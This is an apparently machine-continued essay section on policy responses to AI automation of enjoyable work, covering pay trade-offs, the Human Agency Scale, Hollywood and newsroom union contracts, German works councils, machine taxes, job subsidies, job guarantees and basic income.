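Workers who can turn AI off may still feel they have to use it. The two programmers in the earlier example each valued writing code by hand at $20 a day, but both switched to AI because their firm paid a $60 bonus to whoever shipped more. The firm could instead pay each of them $30 a day for meeting a target they can reach by hand. Both would then write by hand, and the firm would still pay $60 but lose the extra code. The change is worthwhile only if that code is worth less than the $40 of enjoyment the programmers get back.

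An employer can also let workers choose between lower pay for work they enjoy and higher pay for other work. The designer on a fixed scale of $40 an hour values drawing at $10 an hour, and her firm could buy a machine to draw for $35 an hour. The firm could offer its designers $34 an hour to keep drawing or $40 to do other work. She would take the $34, and the firm would save $1 an hour compared with buying the machine. A colleague who values drawing at only $3 an hour would take the $40. This solves the problem of rigid pay and shows the firm who likes drawing most without a survey.

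In Mas and Pallais's research, call-centre applicants made real choices of this kind about schedules and home working, but no trial seems to have let staff accept lower pay to keep a task from AI. A firm that never meant to buy the machine could use it as a threat to cut everyone's pay by $6 an hour, so a union could reasonably ask to see the supplier's quote first. Low-paid workers might also love a task just as much as better-paid ones but be unable to afford the cut.

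### Setting the human share

Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale to describe how much of a task a person does. It has five levels:

| Level | What the person contributes |
|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing; the AI does the whole task |
| H2 | A little input, which helps the AI do its best |
| H3 | An equal share, with better results than either would get alone |
| H4 | Input that the AI needs to finish the task |
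| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the AI can't work |

Levels H1 and H2 correspond roughly to automation, and H3 to H5 to augmentation. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 45.2 percent of the 104 occupations, a larger share than for any other level. Workers tended to want more human involvement than the AI experts thought necessary.

An employer could use the scale to agree with staff on a level for each task, which would be more precise than promising to keep "a human in the loop". But Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration was needed "to complete this task effectively", and told them to consider things like expertise and uncertainty first. Workers considered enjoyment for a separate question about whether they wanted AI to do the task completely. A writer who loves drafting could therefore truthfully choose H2 for that task.

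The definitions also depend on what AI can do. If a model improves until it drafts better alone than with the writer's help, drafting no longer fits the definition of H3, however much the writer likes it. An employer who assigns people only the work that needs human involvement will keep reducing their share as models improve.

It would also help to ask workers how much of a task they want to do themselves. Suppose a report costs $10 to produce at H2 and $16 at H4. If the writer would give up more than $6 to do the larger share of the work, H4 is the better choice, even though the report can be produced without her extra work.

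### What workers want AI to be like

Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers and 197 developers how an AI system should behave, using five-point scales for twelve pairs of traits. They again used GPT-4o to extend the ratings, which then covered 19 sectors of the economy. These were the largest gaps:

| Workers wanted AI to be | Developers preferred it to be | Sectors with a clear gap | Average gap there, in points |
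|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 16 | 1.62 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 2 | 0.85 |
| Flexible | Determined | 9 | 0.74 |

The averages cover only the sectors where the two groups clearly differed, so the typical gap across the economy is smaller. They also ignore the direction of each difference, so ordinary disagreement between raters makes them larger. The gap over politeness is the most believable, because it appeared almost unchanged in the ratings from real people. But many of the developers may never have designed workplace AI, because the researchers recruited people in technical jobs who used AI at least weekly.

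Closing these gaps could make AI less irritating without making work more rewarding. A polite tool that drafts the whole report takes away as much of the drafting as a blunt one. Strictness matters more than bluntness because it limits what workers can decide. Workers' preference for tolerant systems was especially strong in education and social services. A teacher, for example, may want to accept late coursework without a harsh penalty, but the software may not allow it.

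Developers could fix this fairly cheaply by consulting a product's future users before building it. A chatbot's politeness may be one of the easier things to change, since users can often just tell it to be brief.

### What Hollywood's contracts require

Individual employers and workers have little power over what the rest of an industry does. A union contract can bind many companies at once, so none gains an advantage by automating first.

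Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 and kept them in a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The Writers Guild of America's guide *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that a company can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to with the company's consent. The company must also tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI.

One rule in the contract removes much of the financial reason to turn authors into editors, without anyone having to measure how much writers enjoy writing. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Having AI produce the draft and paying a writer to fix it would save $60,000, but the contract treats that writer as the first writer, so the studio still pays $100,000.

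However, the rule protects a writer's pay and credit better than it protects the work she does each day. A studio could still give her an AI-generated draft and pay her in full to rewrite it. According to the WGA summary, the 2026 contract added only that companies must notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and discuss the licence if asked.

The actors' new contract goes further by addressing "synthetics", AI-generated performers that look like real people but aren't recognizable as any particular person. Studios agree that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the synthetic must also add value compared with a digital replica, a copy of a real performer. Studios must notify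 the union and bargain with it. If they break the rules, the union can seek damages larger than the actor's pay.

The limit on damages can affect whether a studio hires an actor. Suppose an actor would cost $10,000, a synthetic performer would cost $2,000, and the studio sees a 50% chance that an outside arbitrator would rule against it for using the synthetic. If damages couldn't exceed the actor's pay, the studio would expect to lose $5,000 and save $8,000, so it would use the synthetic. If damages could reach $30,000, it would expect to lose $15,000 and would hire the actor.

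TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks this uncertainty will deter studios. He expects a dispute to take about a month, which is expensive for a production with sets and crews booked. But an arbitrator could decide that a cheaper film has significant additional value, and then the rule would protect very little.

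The union was expected to ask for something simpler, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned for the role. In the example, the synthetic would cost $12,000, so nobody would use one just to save money. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

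Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract, but only about 19 percent of those eligible voted. In return for these terms, the actors have no right to strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). That is a long time to wait if the undefined phrase turns out to mean little. The contract took effect in July 2026, too recently to show whether it has kept any roles for people.

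### A contract that stopped two AI tools

Journalists at Politico, an American news organization, have successfully enforced an AI clause in their contract. The 2024 contract required the company to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools that could affect their jobs, bargain over them and have people oversee the output. The union said Politico broke these terms when it introduced two tools, one that wrote live summaries of political events and one that produced policy reports for subscribers. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both tools, according to the union's press release, NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026). After months of further negotiation, Politico agreed to shut one down and not to revive the other.

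The union first complained in August 2024 and waited 15 months for a ruling. The arbitrator reportedly objected that the tools were less accurate and accountable than people, not that journalists should keep work they enjoy. The arbitrator might have allowed a more accurate tool introduced with notice and supervision. Notice and bargaining give workers time and a hearing, but they protect rewarding work only if the union makes it a bargaining priority.

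They also protect only people whose unions can win a contract like this, so carers may again be left out.

### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the law gives it some say over new technology. Under the *Works Constitution Act*, an employer has to tell employees how planned changes will affect the content of their work. When the council has to assess AI, it can bring in an expert, and the employer can't dispute the need for one. CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for employers, adds that the council has a right to information and consultation on how technology changes jobs.

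A German works council's strongest relevant right goes beyond consultation and covers devices that monitor people's behaviour or performance. The employer can't introduce one without the council's agreement or, failing that, a decision from a committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair. German courts apply this to any device that could monitor people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Most workplace AI records who used it and when, so a council can often bargain over the whole tool. It could agree to those records in return for preserving tasks that workers enjoy.

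European law also requires a company to inform workers' representatives before it starts using an AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk". *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist from the law firm Covington, lists this among several duties for employers in Germany. None of these duties requires an employer to ask whether people like the work.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers at 440 German companies with works councils in 2025, and council members at 233 of them. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI had risen from four in 2024 to 31, still a small minority. Managers whose companies used AI and had become more productive said they had used the gains in several ways:

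| Use of the gains | Share of these companies, % |
|---|---|
| Improving products and removing errors | 82 |
| Reducing overtime | 70 |
| Creating more challenging jobs | 68 |
| Making work less intense | 47 |
| Cutting staff | 40 |

These figures are encouraging, but they come from managers, who may call a job more challenging when their staff would call it more stressful. Works council members were somewhat more likely than managers to think that AI reduced people's freedom to make decisions. All the companies had works councils, so the survey can't show what would have happened without them.

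heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that new systems caused less stressful intensification of work where management involved the council from the start, which happened in about 53 percent of companies. Managers who consult early may also be better at running a workplace in other ways, so consultation might not be the cause.

The best evidence on what works councils achieve comes from research on industrial robots. ZEW's *Technologisation* describes research that found robots lowered the wages of blue-collar workers in easily automated jobs by about 3.5 percent, and that works councils prevented this fall. Robots also raised productivity more in plants with a council, so councils can apparently protect workers without making automation less profitable. But the researchers measured wages and output, and a council could protect both without making anyone's work more enjoyable.

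The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project is studying whether giving workers a say changes the kind of AI that firms adopt. It runs until September 2028, and many firms will have made their most important choices about AI by then.

### Steering technology

Works councils can choose only among tools that already exist. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how a society could encourage inventions that are better for workers. They focus mainly on wages, and judge an invention by whether it makes workers more productive, whether those workers are poor, and how much of the product's value goes to labour.

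Steering AI toward worker-friendly designs is most useful when the government has no efficient way to help people who lose out. Suppose a worker-friendly design costs the economy $100 in output and gives workers $70. If the government could instead take that $100 in tax and deliver $90 to workers, it should choose the more productive design and send them the money. If waste and bad incentives reduced the $90 to $50, the worker-friendly design would be better.

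Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering at first becomes more valuable as technology makes labour worth less, and then becomes less valuable once labour's value has fallen far enough. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a worker has $10,000 a year apart from her wages, and an extra dollar is worth less to her as she becomes richer, falling with the square of her income. Steering technology raises her wage by 10 percent:

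| Her wage | Raise | Value of each extra dollar to her | Value of the raise to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 6.25 | 6,250 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 20.7 | about 2,070 |

The raise does the most good in the middle row, where she is poor enough to need it badly and her wage is still large enough for 10 percent of it to matter. In the last row, a government that wants to help her should send her money.

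Steering can still be useful after that. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that it should focus more on human well-being as labour loses economic value. If a worker earns $40 an hour, a tool that makes her 10 percent more productive might be worth $4 an hour to her, more than a tool that makes her work more pleasant in a way she values at $3 an hour. If her wage is $5, the first tool is worth 50 cents an hour, and the second could be the better one to invent.

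Trading pay for more enjoyable work is feasible only if the worker has enough money from other sources. Someone trying to live on $5 an hour would give up very little pay for a pleasant afternoon. The argument for caring about well-being therefore depends on first sharing what AI produces.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests that developers learn how their designs affect workers, and that applicants for public research money be required to assess those effects. These assessments would include the identity, meaning, status and companionship that people get from work. Requiring them would cost little, but applicants would soon submit boilerplate unless someone checked later what had happened to the workers.

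### Taxing machines

Tax policy could also change what firms automate. Korinek points out that labour is often the most heavily taxed part of the economy, which encourages firms to replace workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that US taxes took at least a quarter of the income from labour but only about 5 percent of that from equipment and software.

Suppose a semi-retired designer is willing to draw for as little as $30 an hour after tax. Taxes equal to a quarter of her take-home pay raise the cost of hiring her to $37.50, so a firm uses an untaxed machine that costs $35 an hour instead. The machine costs $5 an hour more than the value she puts on her time. Taxing people and machines more evenly would correct this mistake without requiring officials to decide which tasks are enjoyable.

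For someone choosing between two jobs, though, income tax already favours the more enjoyable one, because governments tax pay but not enjoyment. A worker might be choosing between drawing and a job that pays $40 an hour, or $30 after a 25 percent tax. If the enjoyment of drawing is worth $10 an hour to her, she would draw for $20 after tax, which is $26.67 before tax. Without the tax, she would need $30. A general cut in taxes on pay would therefore help enjoyable work in some cases and weaken its advantage in others.

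A special tax on automation is a blunter tool. In the earlier example, the designer is on a $40 pay scale and her firm could use a $35 machine instead. A tax of $6 an hour on the machine would stop the firm from buying it and prevent a net loss of $5 an hour. But if another employee on the same scale does filing that she would pay $10 an hour to avoid, and another $35 machine could do it, the tax would also prevent a net gain of $15 an hour. The tax does more good than harm only if it protects more than three hours of work like the designer's for every hour of work like the filing clerk's. That seems unlikely for a tax on all automation, since people often feel worse at work than almost anywhere else.

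Newer proposals have the same weakness. *Position* (2026) argues for "token taxes" on the small chunks of text that AI models process, but a model may use as many tokens to write a dull form as to write a short story. A better reason to consider such a tax is that it could raise money for people who lose work.

The best argument for slowing automation in general is still the one about job rents and the hardship of displaced workers.

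### Subsidizing jobs

A government could instead pay firms to keep people in rewarding work. The rule discussed earlier supports a subsidy when the work benefits other people or when workers underestimate how much it benefits them. Another reason for a subsidy would be that pay can't adjust.

Most of the money spent on subsidizing rewarding work would go to jobs that were safe anyway. Suppose illustrators do 1,000 hours of work a week, and firms are about to automate 100 of them. A subsidy of $6 an hour keeps illustrators doing those 100 hours, each with a net benefit of $5, for a total of $500. But the government can't tell which hours were at risk, so it subsidizes all 1,000 and pays $6,000. Most of that is a transfer from taxpayers to firms and illustrators, but if raising each dollar of tax wastes 20 cents, the waste is $1,200, which is more than the $500 benefit.

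Firms would also relabel many of their staff as illustrators to claim the subsidy. A narrower subsidy, limited to people who were already in the trade on a past date and ending after a few years, would be harder to abuse.

### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee promises paid work to anyone who can't find it. In October 2020, Austria's public employment service began one for long-term unemployed residents of Marienthal, the town that Jahoda had studied in the 1930s. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated it. About 60 people took part at the beginning, and a randomly chosen half started four months before the others.

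Those with jobs had more income and security. They also reported more structure in their day, more contact with others, higher status and a stronger sense of shared purpose, which are very close to the benefits Jahoda had said unemployment takes away. Their physical health didn't change noticeably. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply compared with similar towns.

The trial covered only one small town, and because income rose along with employment, it can't separate their effects as well as the refugee experiments did. Still, it is good evidence that a created job can provide F, the value of having a job at all. It also counts against the worry that people get nothing from jobs that exist only because a government pays for them. However, no machine was available to do the work better, so the trial doesn't fully answer Cordasco and Véliz's point about self-respect.

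The programme's budget was about €7.4 million, some of which would otherwise have been spent on unemployment benefits. The programme would not help Smith, the programmer, who has never been out of work. A displaced translator might be glad of a guaranteed job in a park but still miss translating.

### An unconditional income

An unconditional income lets people do work they like even if nobody will pay them enough to live on for it. Suppose a furniture-maker needs $25,000 a year to live on, and her chairs bring in $15,000. With another $12,000 a year from the government, she could make chairs full time.

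Korinek suggests a "Seed Universal Income" that would grow automatically with income that doesn't come from labour. It could start small, while most people still live on wages, and become large only if machines did most of the work. This avoids having to predict when that will happen.

In a large American experiment reported in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested roughly the furniture-maker's sum. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. People who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to work at all. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, with estimates precise enough to rule out even fairly small improvements.

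That is disappointing for anyone who hopes a basic income would free people to find more rewarding jobs. But the recipients knew the money would stop after three years, and few people would give up a steady job for a workshop knowing that. A permanent income might change more. The recipients also benefited from the extra leisure, even if their work didn't get better.

A basic income replaces pay and gives people time for things they enjoy. A guaranteed job provides pay along with colleagues, structure and the feeling of earning one's money. The refugees who received cash without a job gained less than those who did paid work, which is a reason to doubt that free time and an income would give most unemployed people what a job does. People who already have a craft they love might do better on a basic income.

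In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 Americans to imagine that robots and computers could do many human jobs. Sixty percent favoured a guaranteed income, and 58 percent favoured a national service programme that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. Pew asked about each policy separately, and many people must have supported both. An even larger share, 85 percent, favoured mostly limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs.

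These answers came five years before ChatGPT and don't mention taxes, so they may not predict how people would vote. But they suggest that many people don't think it's absurd to pay a person to do work a machine could do.

### How firms could get around the rules

Any measure aimed specifically at rewarding work requires somebody to identify it, and gives firms a reason to disguise what they are doing.

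| Measure | Who has to know which tasks people like | An easy way around it | If competitors don't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Each worker | Set targets that only AI users can meet | The firm needs lower pay or loyal customers |
| Notice and bargaining | The union or works council | Call the deployment a trial | Work moves to firms without a contract |
| Tax on machines | Nobody | Buy the service from abroad | Imports become cheaper than home production |
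| Wage subsidy | Officials | Rename jobs | Taxpayers cover the difference |
| Ban on AI for a task | Officials | Have a person approve the AI's output | Customers buy elsewhere |

Calling a deployment a trial may be a common tactic, and it is at least a common source of conflict. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that where management doesn't regularly involve the works council, the two often argue about how long AI pilot projects should last.

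Firms could get around a ban in ways that make work worse than if there were no ban. If the law requires a person to write every report, a firm can have AI write it and pay someone to click "approve". Hosanagar and Ahn's students were least satisfied with a similar arrangement. Rules that require human oversight are often sensible for safety, but they can create a lot of the checking that people who love writing would most like to avoid. A rule meant to protect enjoyment would have to specify what the person does, as the five levels of the Human Agency Scale are meant to, and inspectors would struggle to tell afterwards whether a report was written at level H4 or H2.

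Competition limits the lighter measures too. If one design firm keeps people drawing at $40 an hour while its rivals use $35 machines, it has to cover the $5 difference. Its designers might accept less pay, or customers might pay more for drawings by people. Otherwise the firm will shrink and protect fewer designers' jobs. An agreement across the industry solves this as long as customers can't easily buy from someone outside it. The Hollywood contracts cover the major studios, but they don't bind someone making videos at home with an AI-generated cast.

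### Bans, taxes and lighter measures

A ban also blocks deployments regardless of how much they would save. Suppose three deployments would save $2, $8 and $50 an hour, and each would destroy enjoyment worth $10 an hour. Banning all three would prevent net losses of $8 and $2 but give up a net gain of $40, leaving people $30 an hour worse off than doing nothing. A tax of $10 an hour on each deployment would stop the first two and let the third go ahead, leaving people $10 an hour better off than doing nothing.

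But the tax works this well only if somebody knows that the enjoyment is worth $10. A government that guessed $60 would stop all three deployments, as a ban would. The lighter measures are useful partly because they show what the enjoyment is worth. The wage offer to designers and the diaries described earlier both do this directly, and the diaries cost little compared with what a large deployment saves.

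Mistakes with the lighter measures are also easier to undo. If designers turn out not to care about drawing, they will take the $40 and the firm can buy the machine. But people come to depend on a tax or ban, including some whose work was never especially rewarding, and they will campaign to keep it.

Diaries, consultation and taxes on using machines come too late to prevent the meaning externality, which can begin when a new capability is announced. Taxing those announcements would be absurd, and would encourage firms to withhold information the public ought to have. Stopping developers from exaggerating what their products can do would at least prevent the part of the loss that comes from false beliefs, and existing rules against misleading advertising could already cover some of this exaggeration.

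A union or government that restricts AI should set an end date for the restriction. Hollywood's contracts expire in 2030, when both sides will know much more about what synthetic actors can do and whether audiences want to watch them.
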